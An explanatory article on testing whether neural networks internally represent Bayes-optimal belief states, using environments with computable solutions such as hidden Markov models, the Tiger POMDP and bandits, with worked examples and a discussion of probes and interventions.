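# Testing whether neural networks represent beliefs in environments with known optimal solutions

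## What is a belief state, and why look for one where the right answer is known?

A belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states of an environment, given everything observed so far. Engineers and planners have long used such distributions. For example, a robot that cannot see where it is can keep a running estimate of where it might be. At least since 2018, machine learning researchers have asked whether neural networks form such estimates without being taught to. They train a network on an artificial environment so small that anyone who has its rules can compute the ideal belief state at every step, then search the network's internal activity for a match. This tests both the network and the method used to read its activity.

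Most research interest in what neural networks believe concerns large language models, but natural text gives no way to check the answer. A common method is to fit a truth probe, a simple classifier that separates statements labelled true from those labelled false using the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally for a given input). In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fitted probes on 800 true and 800 false statements to test whether a model that plays Darwin also comes to believe what Darwin believed. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, training the language model Llama 3.3 70B on in-character answers raised the falsehoods of the character's era by only 0.05. They conclude that this sort of role-play is shallow. They may well be right, but nobody knows what estimate the model held of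 those statements before the training or what it should have held afterwards, so nobody can tell whether a change of 0.05 is correct. They also acknowledge that the probes may track something else, such as how coherent a statement is or how likely it is to appear.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) explains two difficulties behind this. First, the labels come from people, not from the model. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no belief about it, and the probe is still trained to classify the statement as false. Second, the scores are ambiguous, because a value of 0.5 could come from an unsure model or a weak probe. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin, 2026) finds that there is still no systematic way to test whether the word "belief" applies to these systems, and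 proposes a test based only on behaviour. The test infers a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and checks whether that number predicts the model's replies to new prompts. The number is a useful predictor for highly capable models, but the test doesn't show what happens inside them.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, attribute the problem to natural language having no true posterior, meaning no agreed probability distribution that a reader should hold after seeing the evidence. They instead use tasks whose posterior has an exact formula, and compare these tasks to wind tunnels.

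### Hidden Markov models and the belief update

The simplest such task uses a hidden Markov model (HMM), a process that moves at random among unseen states and emits visible symbols. *Hidden Markov Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) starts with the Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one, and extends it to the HMM, where an observer sees only the symbols. To specify an HMM, a researcher lists the states and symbols, picks a starting distribution, and writes a table $T^{(x)}$ for each symbol $x$. The entry $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses this convention.

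Suppose an observer has all the tables but sees only the symbols. Let $b(i)$ be the probability that the observer gives to state $i$. When symbol $x$ arrives, the new belief is

$$b'(j)=\frac{\sum_i b(i)\,T^{(x)}_{ij}}{\sum_{i,k} b(i)\,T^{(x)}_{ik}}$$

The numerator adds up the probabilities of all routes into state $j$ that emit $x$, each weighted by the probability of its starting state. The denominator is the observer's forecast for $x$, the total probability it gave to $x$ before seeing it, and dividing by it makes the new belief sum to one. This is Bayes' rule, with the old belief as prior, the table as likelihood and the new belief as posterior. The observer can calculate the forecast from the table and its old belief, so the belief is all it needs to keep track of. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) describes the optimal forecast as the average of the next-symbol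 probabilities over the posterior.

Agarwal and colleagues attach symbols to states instead of to moves. Their update, the forward algorithm, multiplies the probability of arriving in state $s$ by the probability $E(o \mid s)$ that $s$ emits the observed symbol $o$, and then rescales:

$$b'(s)\propto E(o\mid s)\sum_{s'}T(s\mid s')\,b(s')$$

In this literature, "belief" means only that posterior over hidden states. Whether a network that carried one would believe anything in the sense that people do is a separate, philosophical question.

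### The Zero-One-Random process by hand

Shai and colleagues introduce the update with a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three hidden states: about to emit 0, about to emit 1, and about to emit the random bit. The beliefs below list the probabilities of these states in that order. An observer who arrives at an unknown point in the cycle starts with the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

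Suppose the first visible symbol is a 1. The state that emits 0 cannot have produced it. The state that emits 1 always produces a 1 and then moves to the random state, so the random state gets a weight of 1/3. The random state produces a 1 half the time and then moves to the state that emits 0, so the state that emits 0 gets a weight of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The weights add up to 1/2, and dividing each by 1/2 gives the belief state (1/3, 0, 2/3).

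Now a 0 arrives. If the process was about to emit 0, it is now about to emit 1, and this case has weight 1/3. If it was in the random state, it emitted 0 with probability 1/2 and is now about to emit 0, so this case has weight 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Dividing each weight by their total, 2/3, gives the new belief (1/2, 1/2, 0).

Two different beliefs can give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for the next two. Under (1/2, 1/2, 0), the next symbol is a 1 with probability 1/2. Under the uniform belief at the start, the probability is 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2, which is also 1/2. But under the uniform belief, the next two symbols are 00 with probability 1/6, because the process can emit a random bit that happens to be 0, followed by the fixed 0. Under (1/2, 1/2, 0), the pair 00 is impossible, because the process will emit either 0 and then 1, or 1 and then a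 random bit.

Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026) note in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* that only seven belief states are reachable in this process. Applying the update to each gives the following forecasts.

| Symbols seen | Belief (0, 1, random) | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | Chance that the one after it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
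| 1 | (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 11 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 00 or 100 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1/2 |
| 01 or 101 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |

After at most three symbols, an observer knows which state the process is in, and from then on the belief moves among the three certain states. Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and the arrangement of all reachable points is the belief geometry of the process. Here it consists of seven points. Other HMMs with three states have infinitely many reachable beliefs, which can form a fractal.

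The rows with a one-half chance of a 1 matter most for experiments, because three different beliefs share that forecast. A network gives telling evidence of a belief state if its activations after the symbols 10 differ from those after 01 in the way the beliefs do. Being able to read the value 1/2 off its activations after 10 is not evidence of a belief state, since any competent next-symbol predictor must produce that value.

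### What a predictor has to remember

Shai and colleagues argue that training on next-symbol prediction gives a network a reason to distinguish beliefs that share the same next-symbol forecast, because a difference in the distant future eventually becomes a difference in the next symbol. In Zero-One-Random this takes one step. If a 0 follows each of the three situations with a one-half forecast (nothing seen, 10 and 01), the chance that a 1 comes next is 2/3, 1 and 0 respectively. A predictor that had stored only its forecast of one half would have to treat all three alike, so its next forecast would be wrong for at least two of them.

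Statisticians express this with a sufficient statistic, a summary of the history that loses nothing relevant to prediction or action. Shalizi and Shalizi (2014), in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, define a summary of a sequence as sufficient if it carries as much information about the whole future as the entire past does. Equivalently, two histories may share a summary only if they leave the same distribution over all future symbols. Next-step sufficiency is a weaker property that requires this only for the next symbol. A next-step sufficient summary is also sufficient for the whole future if its new value can be computed from its old value and the latest symbol. The belief state meets both conditions. The bare forecast in Zero-One-Random is next-step sufficient but can't be updated this way, because a forecast of one half followed by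 a 0 can lead to three different forecasts.

Sufficient statistics matter for decisions as well as predictions. *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* recounts a theorem of Blackwell and Girshick showing that the best strategy under any loss function needs only a sufficient statistic, not the full data.

A sufficient statistic is minimal if it keeps only the information needed for prediction. Formally, it must be a function of every other sufficient statistic. Shalizi and Shalizi build one by putting two histories in the same class exactly when they give the same distribution over the future. These classes are the "causal states" of the process, and Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, prove that no smaller representation allows accurate prediction.

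A belief state is always sufficient for prediction but need not be minimal. For example, a machine with two hidden states, one entered after every head and the other after every tail, can generate fair coin tosses. The belief is (1, 0) after a head and (0, 1) after a tail, but the forecast is the same either way, so the minimal sufficient statistic is a constant. An experimenter who searched a network for that two-state belief would be looking for something the task does not require. This is a real risk because infinitely many HMMs generate any given process, as Shai and colleagues point out. They expect networks to represent beliefs over the states of a minimal HMM. Zero-One-Random avoids this problem because no two rows of the table agree in both forecast columns, so a perfect predictor must keep all seven beliefs distinct.

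### Adding actions

An HMM runs on regardless of who watches it. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds actions and rewards, and an agent must act in it without seeing the state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations and three functions. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward. $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observation $o$ after action $a$ has led to $s'$. The belief update becomes

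$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the probability of reaching each state after the action, given the old belief. The factor $O$ then weights each state by how likely the observation is there. The denominator again makes the result sum to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four cells, the third of which is the goal. The agent can tell only whether it is on the goal. Each move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and an agent that would hit the end of the corridor stays put. It starts in one of the three other cells with equal probability, so its belief is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief is (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). After a second move east with the same result, its belief is (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). If the first move had been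 west, the same observation would have given (0.90, 0.05, 0, 0.05). The agent's belief depends on its actions as well as its observations, so a network in its place would have to take both into account.

Kaelbling and colleagues argue that an agent must track more than the most probable cell, because a lost agent may do best to stop and read a map, and it can choose that only if it registers its own uncertainty. The full distribution over cells is enough, because given this belief state, no further data about the past would raise the agent's expected reward. A lecture in MIT's *Discrete partially observable domains* (2025) concludes that a policy can therefore be a mapping from belief states to actions. Finding the best such mapping is a separate and much harder computation.

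### Networks, probes and interventions

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable weights. Training changes the weights to reduce a loss, which for a sequence predictor is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the symbol that came next, averaged over the data. Agarwal and colleagues show in a short proof that, with unlimited data and capacity, the best attainable predictor is the one that follows from the Bayesian posterior. The proof holds for every type of network but constrains only the outputs, so experiments are needed to find out how a network works internally.

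A recurrent network processes one input at a time and keeps a vector of activations, its state, between inputs. At each step it computes a new state from the old one and the latest input. The belief update has the same form, so the recurrent state is an obvious place to look for a belief. A stronger reason to look there is that the state is the network's only memory, so it must hold everything in the past that is relevant to the entire future if the network predicts the next symbol as well as possible. This follows from a theorem that Shai and colleagues take from Shalizi and Crutchfield.

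Transformers, the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, *Transformers*, 2025), can instead consult every earlier position in the input directly. Each position has a residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads and adds to (Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2025). Attention layers move information from one position's stream to another's, while feedforward layers process each position by itself. A transformer could therefore compute its forecast afresh from all the symbols in view, without passing a summary along. For this reason, Shai and colleagues hypothesize, but do not prove, that an optimal transformer holds the full belief somewhere across the layers of each position's stream.

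A probe is a simple model fitted to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Shai and colleagues use linear regression to find the matrix $W$ and offset $c$ that make $Wa+c$ as close to $b$ as possible over many inputs, where $a$ is the vector of activations and $b$ is the ideal belief. The probe should be simple because a sufficiently powerful one could take a plain record of past symbols from the activations and carry out the Bayesian calculation itself. Its success would then reveal little about the network. Even a linear probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the network uses it.

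Researchers test whether it does through intervention, which means deliberately changing the activations and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. Consider a recurrent network trained on Zero-One-Random that has just read 1 and then 0. A researcher alters its state so that the probe's reading moves from (1/2, 1/2, 0) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the network relies on that belief, its forecast for the next symbol should stay at one half. But if it then reads another 0, the probability it gives to a following 1 should be 2/3, whereas without the change it would have been 1. Researchers can run a rougher version of this test on language models. Sturgeon and colleagues cite earlier work in which shifting activations along a "truth" direction made models more truthful, but no theory specifies how large the effect should have been.

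### The logic of the test

The experiment has three steps: compute the ideal belief for every sequence, train a network without showing it those beliefs, and compare its activations with them. Training a network to report the beliefs would show only that it can learn to do so. *Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (Guo, Azar and colleagues, 2018), an early study in simulated rooms and mazes, avoided this problem. It trained a recurrent network to predict what an agent would observe, then trained a separate network to read the agent's position from the recurrent state, and blocked the second network's error signal from reaching the first. It scored the readings against the agent's true position. This score measures accuracy, but even an ideal observer is sometimes wrong about where it is. A comparison with the ideal belief can distinguish unavoidable uncertainty from a failing of the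 network.

Knowing the exact answer also makes failures informative. If a network's forecasts fall short of the optimum, the researcher can measure the shortfall and has no reason to expect a perfect belief inside the network. If the forecasts are optimal but the probe finds nothing, the probe becomes suspect. For example, a recurrent network that forecasts Zero-One-Random optimally must distinguish the seven beliefs in some form, so a probe that fails to find them is at fault.

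## In which environments can the optimal beliefs and actions be computed?

To test a network that only predicts, a researcher has to compute little more than the ideal belief. If the network acts, the researcher also needs the best action at every belief.

### Prediction tasks: the belief is enough

In an HMM with $n$ hidden states, each belief update takes about $n^2$ multiplications, however long the sequence is. An ordinary computer can therefore track beliefs over thousands of hidden states.

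Other prediction tasks hide a fixed number instead of a moving state. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained recurrent networks on ten of them, in episodes of 20 steps. In the simplest, a program picks the bias $\theta$ of a coin at the start of each episode, and the network must give the probability of heads before every toss. Since $\theta$ can be any number between 0 and 1, the belief is a curve over infinitely many possibilities. Two numbers describe it completely if the program draws $\theta$ from a beta distribution, a family of curves with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The posterior after a toss is then another beta distribution, with $\alpha$ raised by one for heads or $\beta$ raised by one for tails. Statisticians call a prior conjugate if the posterior always stays in the same family. All ten tasks have conjugate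 priors, with these updates:

| Observation $x$ | Prior | Update | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss (1 or 0) | Beta($\alpha,\beta$) over the bias | $\alpha+x$, $\beta+1-x$ | 1 with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ |
| One of three symbols | Dirichlet($\alpha_1,\alpha_2,\alpha_3$) over their probabilities | add 1 to the $\alpha$ of the symbol seen | symbol $i$ with probability $\alpha_i/(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3)$ |
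| Gaussian, known precision $\tau$ | Gaussian over the mean, with mean $m$ and precision $p$ | $m$ becomes $(pm+\tau x)/(p+\tau)$, $p$ becomes $p+\tau$ | Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $1/p+1/\tau$ |
| Exponential waiting time | Gamma($\alpha,\beta$) over the rate | $\alpha+1$, $\beta+x$ | Lomax($\alpha,\beta$), a long-tailed distribution |

Under Beta(1, 1), every bias is equally likely. Three heads and a tail turn it into Beta(4, 2), so the predicted probability of heads is 2/3. In the Gaussian case, precision is one over the variance. If $m=0$ and $p=\tau=1$, an observation of 2 moves the mean to 1 and the precision to 2. A further observation of 4 moves the mean to 2, only a third of the way from 1 to 4, because the belief is now more precise.

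Linear regression works in the same way. Suppose that $y=wx$ plus Gaussian noise of precision $\tau$, with the weight $w$ unknown. If the current belief about $w$ is Gaussian with mean $m$ and precision $p$, each pair $(x,y)$ increases the precision by $\tau x^2$ and changes the mean to $(pm+\tau xy)/(p+\tau x^2)$. With several weights, $m$ becomes a vector and $p$ a matrix, and the update still requires only solving linear equations.

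### The Tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the harder case with the Tiger problem. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the reward door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen, at a loss of 1 point, and it hears a growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.85. After the agent opens either door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

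The belief is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. It starts at 0.5, where opening a door has an expected reward of (10 − 100)/2 = −45. One growl from the left raises it to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door would now bring 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, which is still a bad bet. If a second growl comes from the left, the belief is

$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2+0.15^2}\approx 0.970$$

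and the expected reward for opening rises to about +6.7. Each growl from the left multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each growl from the right divides them by the same factor. A left growl and a right growl therefore cancel out, and the belief depends only on how far one side is ahead.

| Lead of one side in growls | Belief that the tiger is on that side | Expected reward for opening the other door |
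|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.850 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |
| 4 | 0.999 | +9.9 |

With only one action left, the agent should open a door if its belief exceeds 0.9, because opening then earns more on average than the −1 for listening. With more actions left, the table isn't enough to determine the best action. At a lead of two, opening earns 6.7 on average. Listening again earns −1, but one more agreeing growl would raise the average for opening to 9.4. Whether to listen again depends on how much the agent can gain from the extra information later.

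### Value iteration over beliefs

Value iteration answers this by working backwards from the end. Let $V_t(b)$ be the best total reward the agent can expect from belief $b$ with $t$ steps to go, and let $V_0(b)=0$. Then

$$V_t(b)=\max_a\Big[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_o \Pr(o\mid a,b)\,V_{t-1}(b'_{a,o})\Big]$$

where $b'_{a,o}$ is the updated belief after action $a$ and observation $o$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number up to 1, shrinks rewards for each step of delay. The first sum is the expected immediate reward. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that this looks odd, as if the agent earned rewards merely for believing that it is in a good state. But the belief comes from a correct model, so its probabilities are the true frequencies and the sum is the reward the agent will really receive on average.

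With a belief of 0.970, two steps to go and no discounting, the agent does better to listen than to open a door. If it opens a door, its reward is 6.7 on average and the tiger then moves to a random door. The best last action is to listen for −1, so the total is 5.7. If the agent listens first, it gets −1. With probability 0.83, the growl agrees with its belief and it then opens a door for 9.4 on average. Otherwise, its belief falls back to 0.85 and its best action is to listen again for −1. The expected total is about 6.6.

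Kaelbling and colleagues find that with two or three steps left, an optimal agent never needs to open a door, however confident it is. With four or more left, it should open one at some beliefs. In the discounted problem, the optimal policy is the same whenever about 56 or more steps remain. Under that policy, an agent that starts out ignorant listens until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other, then opens the door on the side with fewer growls. If hearing accuracy drops to 0.65, the required difference is five growls.

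A small change in the rules can change the optimal policy. Suppose that opening a door ends the episode and that there is no discounting or time limit. At a lead of two, opening still earns 6.7, but the agent should wait for a lead of three, which earns about 7.8 after subtracting the penalty for listening. In the restarting version, waiting also delays the next round, so the agent should open at a lead of two. Over a long run, this earns an average of about 1.08 per step, compared with about 0.98 for opening at a lead of three. The beliefs are the same in both versions, but a researcher who used the optimal policy from one version to test an agent trained on the other would wrongly conclude that the agent was at fault.

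The formula covers a continuum of beliefs, so a computer needs a way to store $V_t$. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) divides the line from 0 to 1 into a grid. For finite horizons, policy trees give an exact solution. A policy tree is a complete plan, with a first action, then a second action for each possible observation, and so on. A fixed tree's expected reward is the average of its rewards in the different hidden states, weighted by the belief, so plotting it against the belief gives a straight line. The best value at each belief is the height of the topmost line. In Tiger with one step to go, the line for listening crosses the lines for opening the two doors at 0.1 and 0.9. With two steps to go there are 27 trees, but Kaelbling and colleagues show that only five are ever needed. The topmost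 edge always curves upwards towards the ends, because an agent that is nearly certain can choose better actions. Information therefore has value, and listening is worthwhile when the expected gain exceeds the penalty for listening.

### Bandits

A bandit is a slot machine with several arms whose payoffs the player doesn't know. In the simplest version that Mikulik and colleagues use, there are two arms, and each pays 1 with its own hidden probability and 0 otherwise. A program draws both probabilities from Beta(1, 1) at the start of each episode. The player pulls one arm at each of 20 steps, with a discount factor of 0.95, and must balance learning about the arms against earning from the one that seems better.

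Each step has four possible outcomes, a win or a loss on either arm, so there are $4^{20}$, or about $1.1\times10^{12}$, possible histories of 20 pulls. But the belief about each arm is a beta distribution that depends only on its wins and losses, so the player needs only four counts. There are only 10,626 possible sets of counts across all stages from the start to the 20th pull. On average, about a hundred million histories share each set. An agent that plays optimally must act as if it knew only the counts, although it may still remember the order of events.

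The best policy again comes from working backwards. Write $c$ for the four counts and $c'$ for the counts after the next pull. The value of pulling arm $a$ is

$$Q(a\mid c)=\sum_{r\in\{0,1\}}p(r\mid c,a)\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(a'\mid c')\Big]$$

and it is zero once the episode is over. Mikulik and colleagues write out this recursion, describe the naive computation as intractable, and use a different method, the Gittins index. The recursion is indeed hopeless if it branches over histories. If it instead fills in a table of counts, it has only 8,855 decisions to evaluate. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, lists the supposed difficulty of such problems among the field's myths. His program solved 60 steps in about four milliseconds, and a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold the full solution for up to 1,440 steps.

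### Is the Gittins index the right reference?

The Gittins index puts a price on an arm. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, explains it as the most that a rational player would pay per round to play that arm alone, with the right to stop at any time. For example, take an untried arm with a Beta(1, 1) prior. With one round left, it is worth its expected payoff, 1/2. With two rounds left, it is worth more. A player who wins the first round now expects 2/3 from the arm and should go on, while one who loses expects 1/3 and should stop. At a price of $c$ per round the player breaks even when

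$$\tfrac12-c+0.95\times\tfrac12\times\big(\tfrac23-c\big)=0$$

which gives $c\approx0.554$. If the game never ends, an early win can pay off for a long time, and the index of the same arm is about 0.76.

Gittins proved that in an infinitely long game with a constant discount factor, the best policy is always to pull the arm with the highest index. Each arm's index can be computed separately, so a table for up to 20 pulls needs only 231 entries, one for each pair of win and loss counts. The table is no larger for ten arms, although they have about $1.4\times10^{11}$ possible joint counts.

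The index for an endless problem is only approximate in a 20-step episode. Since $0.95^{20}$ is about 0.36, more than a third of the total weight in the endless problem falls on steps that the agent never plays. On the last step, the best choice is the arm with the higher expected reward, but the index still adds a bonus of 0.26 to an untried arm for information that the agent can no longer use. Lattimore notes that the index policy is not optimal when the horizon is finite, and that it is optimal in general only for geometric discounting. Counterexamples with win-or-lose arms were already known, and he adds one for Gaussian rewards. Jacko also treats the index as an approximation that improves as the horizon grows. In the undiscounted trials that he studies, a discounted index tends to explore too little, because discounting gives too little weight to later steps.

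So the Gittins policy is not exactly optimal for these episodes, and for win-or-lose arms the table of counts would have been a better reference and taken very little computation. The loss of reward is probably small. Still, a trained agent could in principle earn more than the "optimal" player, and Mikulik and colleagues would count this as a discrepancy, since they measure the absolute difference in reward. Kuo and colleagues also use Gittins indices, for 40-step episodes. The mismatch there is smaller, since about 13% of the discount weight falls after the episode ends, and the exact table would have 135,751 entries. With Gaussian rewards, the belief about an arm can vary continuously, so no finite table is exact and an approximation is easier to defend.

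None of this affects the beliefs. The four counts are the same whatever the horizon, and their sum is the number of steps played, so they are also sufficient for a policy that accounts for the approaching end. Comparisons of internal states with the counts therefore remain valid, even where comparisons of actions or rewards must allow for a small difference.

### Why exact solutions stop at small problems

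Tiger has only two states, three actions and two observations, but its policy trees soon become too numerous to list. There are 3 trees with one step, 27 with two, 2,187 with three and more than 14 million with four. The MIT lecture gives the general number as about $|A|^{|O|^H}$ for horizon $H$, where $|A|$ and $|O|$ are the numbers of actions and observations. The exponent itself grows exponentially with $H$. Kaelbling and colleagues slow this growth by discarding every tree that is not the best for any belief. Five two-step trees remain, so they need to build only 75 three-step candidates. In some problems, however, the number of remaining trees also keeps growing.

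A grid over beliefs is limited instead by the number of states. A belief over $n$ states has $n-1$ free numbers. With 100 values for each number, the grid needs 100 points for two states, 10,000 for three and $10^{20}$ for eleven. The number of states also grows quickly. An environment with 20 hidden yes-or-no facts has over a million states, so even updating the belief takes a lot of computation unless the facts are independent or have some other helpful structure.

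Better algorithms cannot remove the problem altogether. *A fast point-based algorithm for POMDPs* cites two results to explain why exact solutions are hard to compute. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that finding the best policy over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists think no fast general method exists for such problems. Madani and colleagues (1999) proved that some questions about the best policy over an infinite horizon are undecidable, so no algorithm can answer them in every case. These are worst-case results, and particular environments can be easy. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2000) concludes that exact methods are practical only for very simple problems, and Kuo and colleagues repeat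 the point 25 years later.

### Environments designed to stay solvable

Designers get around these limits by choosing environments in which the belief needs few numbers. Mikulik and colleagues do it with conjugate priors. Kuo and colleagues use the ordinary two-armed bandit and five further kinds of task:

| Task | What is hidden | Belief | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary Tiger | the tiger's door | 1 number | 20–30 |
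| Dynamic Tiger | the door of a tiger that changes sides with probability 0.1 per step | 1 number | 30–40 |
| Dynamic bandit | whether each of two arms is in its good or bad state | 2 numbers | 300 |
| Oracle bandit | which of ten arms is the target | 10 probabilities | 6 |
| Latent goal cart | whether the goal is at +1 or −1 | 1 number | 30 |

Making the tiger move has a large effect on the belief. Suppose that hearing accuracy is 0.8 and the agent hears a growl from the left and then one from the right. The belief in "left" falls to about 0.42, rather than returning to 0.5 as it would with a stationary tiger, because the older growl may be out of date. The order of the growls now matters, so counting how many came from each side is no longer enough to compute the belief. Movement also limits how certain the agent can become. At an accuracy of 0.7, the harder of the two settings, even an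 endless run of growls from one side cannot push the belief above about 0.92, while opening a door has a positive expected reward only above 0.91.

In the dynamic bandit, an arm typically gives a reward with probability 0.9 in its good state and 0.1 in its bad state, and it switches states with probability 0.1 per step. Gittins's theorem doesn't apply because it requires that an arm's state change only when the arm is pulled. Kuo and colleagues therefore run value iteration on a grid over the beliefs about the two arms. In one variant, the second arm switches with probability 0.5, so its past doesn't help predict its future and an ideal agent needs to track only the first arm.

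In the oracle bandit, gathering information lowers the immediate reward but raises later rewards. The bandit has eleven arms. One of the first ten, the target, gives a reward of 5, and the other nine give 1. The eleventh, the oracle, gives a tenth of the target's number, so a reward of 0.3 reveals that arm 3 is the target. Pulling one of the ten ordinary arms at random earns 1.4 on average, while the oracle earns only 0.55. But over six pulls, an agent that pulls the oracle first and then the target five times earns 25.55 on average before discounting, compared with 14.4 for one that tries the ordinary arms in turn until it finds the target. The optimal policy can be stated in one line, so no planning algorithm is needed to compute it.

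This task also shows why designers can't always replace exact planning with an approximation that takes less compute. The MIT lecture describes a common shortcut, QMDP, which picks the best action on the assumption that the hidden state will become visible on the next step. Under that assumption, there is no reason to give up reward for information. QMDP would therefore pull a random ordinary arm instead of the oracle, and would do the same at the next step if it had not found the target. An agent that had learned the task perfectly would look wrong when compared with QMDP.

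The latent goal cart extends the approach to continuous actions and observations. An agent sets the velocity of a cart on a straight track, and a hidden goal lies at +1 or −1. The agent observes its position $x$, and its reward is minus its distance from the goal, plus Gaussian noise. The reward thus doubles as evidence about the goal. If the cart is between the two possible goals and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, a reward of $r$ changes the log-odds of "+1" by

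$$\frac{2x(r+1)}{\sigma^2}$$

At the midpoint this is zero, because both goals are equally far away and the reward is the same for either one. The agent has to move to one side to learn anything. Kuo and colleagues designed the cart as a simplified version of Half-Cheetah-Dir, a simulated robot task in which an agent must work out which way to run. The robot has many joints, and nobody can compute its optimal policy exactly. The cart task keeps the uncertainty about direction but removes the robot's body, so the belief is a single number and the problem is simple enough for value iteration.

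### What makes a good test

The optimal answer must be computable, and it should also be unique. A belief depends on the prior as well as the data. After a single head, the forecast for another is 2/3 under a Beta(1, 1) prior but 2/7 under a Beta(1, 5) prior, both of which Mikulik and colleagues used in their experiments. The researcher must therefore compute the reference from exactly the distribution that generated the training data. Even then, more than one action may be optimal. Both arms of a symmetric bandit are equally good at the start, so agents that always begin with different arms can both be optimal. For this reason, Mikulik and colleagues compare bandit agents by the reward they earn and not by their action probabilities.

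The environment should have too many cases for a network to memorise. An optimal agent in stationary Tiger with an accuracy of 0.85 passes through only five beliefs, with leads from −2 to 2, and the Zero-One-Random process has only seven beliefs. A network could handle either with a small lookup table, without learning a general rule for updating beliefs. Memorisation is much less likely in the two-armed bandit. Mikulik and colleagues trained for $10^8$ steps with batches of 16, so even if every step had used 16 new episodes, the network could have seen at most 0.15% of the possible histories. Researchers also use the Mess3 process, a three-state HMM with infinitely many reachable beliefs, and the bijection task, in which a network must infer a random one-to-one code.

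Some distinct beliefs should lead to the same forecast of the next observation, as they do in Zero-One-Random. Coin tossing has this property. Beta(2, 2) and Beta(6, 6) both forecast heads with probability 1/2, but after one more head the forecasts are 0.60 and 0.54, so the network must keep track of how much evidence it has seen. The Gaussian and exponential tasks lack this property. In the Gaussian task the forecast has mean $m$ and variance $1/p+1/\tau$, and $\tau$ is fixed, so the forecast determines the whole belief. In the exponential task the forecast has the same two parameters as the belief. If a network trained on either task forecasts well, reading the belief from it with a probe therefore adds no further evidence that it represents beliefs.

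In a task with actions, the best policy should depend on the belief. Tiger partly satisfies this, since a belief of 0.85 calls for listening and one of 0.97 for opening a door. But Kaelbling and colleagues show that an agent can follow the long-run policy without storing any probabilities. It only needs to track its position among a few nodes of a diagram, one for each relevant lead, so it can play optimally with a memory far cruder than the belief over all histories. Bandits require more information about the belief than the expected payoffs. With two steps left, an untried arm and one with nine wins and nine losses both have an expected payoff of 1/2, but their indices are 0.554 and 0.508, so the untried arm is the better choice.

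## How is a network compared with the optimal solution?

One network that forecasts the flips of a coin with unknown bias might keep a running count of heads and tails, while another might store every flip in order. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, both would give heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$, which is optimal if every bias was equally likely at the start. But after 20 flips the counting network would be in one of 21 states, one for each possible number of heads, while the recording network would be in one of $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$. Researchers compare networks with the optimal solution by behaviour, probing, mapping states in both directions and intervention, but most of these comparisons cannot distinguish the two coin networks.

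### Behaviour

For prediction tasks, Mikulik and colleagues feed the same observations to the network and to the optimal predictor, then measure how far apart the forecasts are:

$$d=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_t^{\mathrm{Opt}}\,\big\|\,\pi_t^{\mathrm{Net}}\big),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

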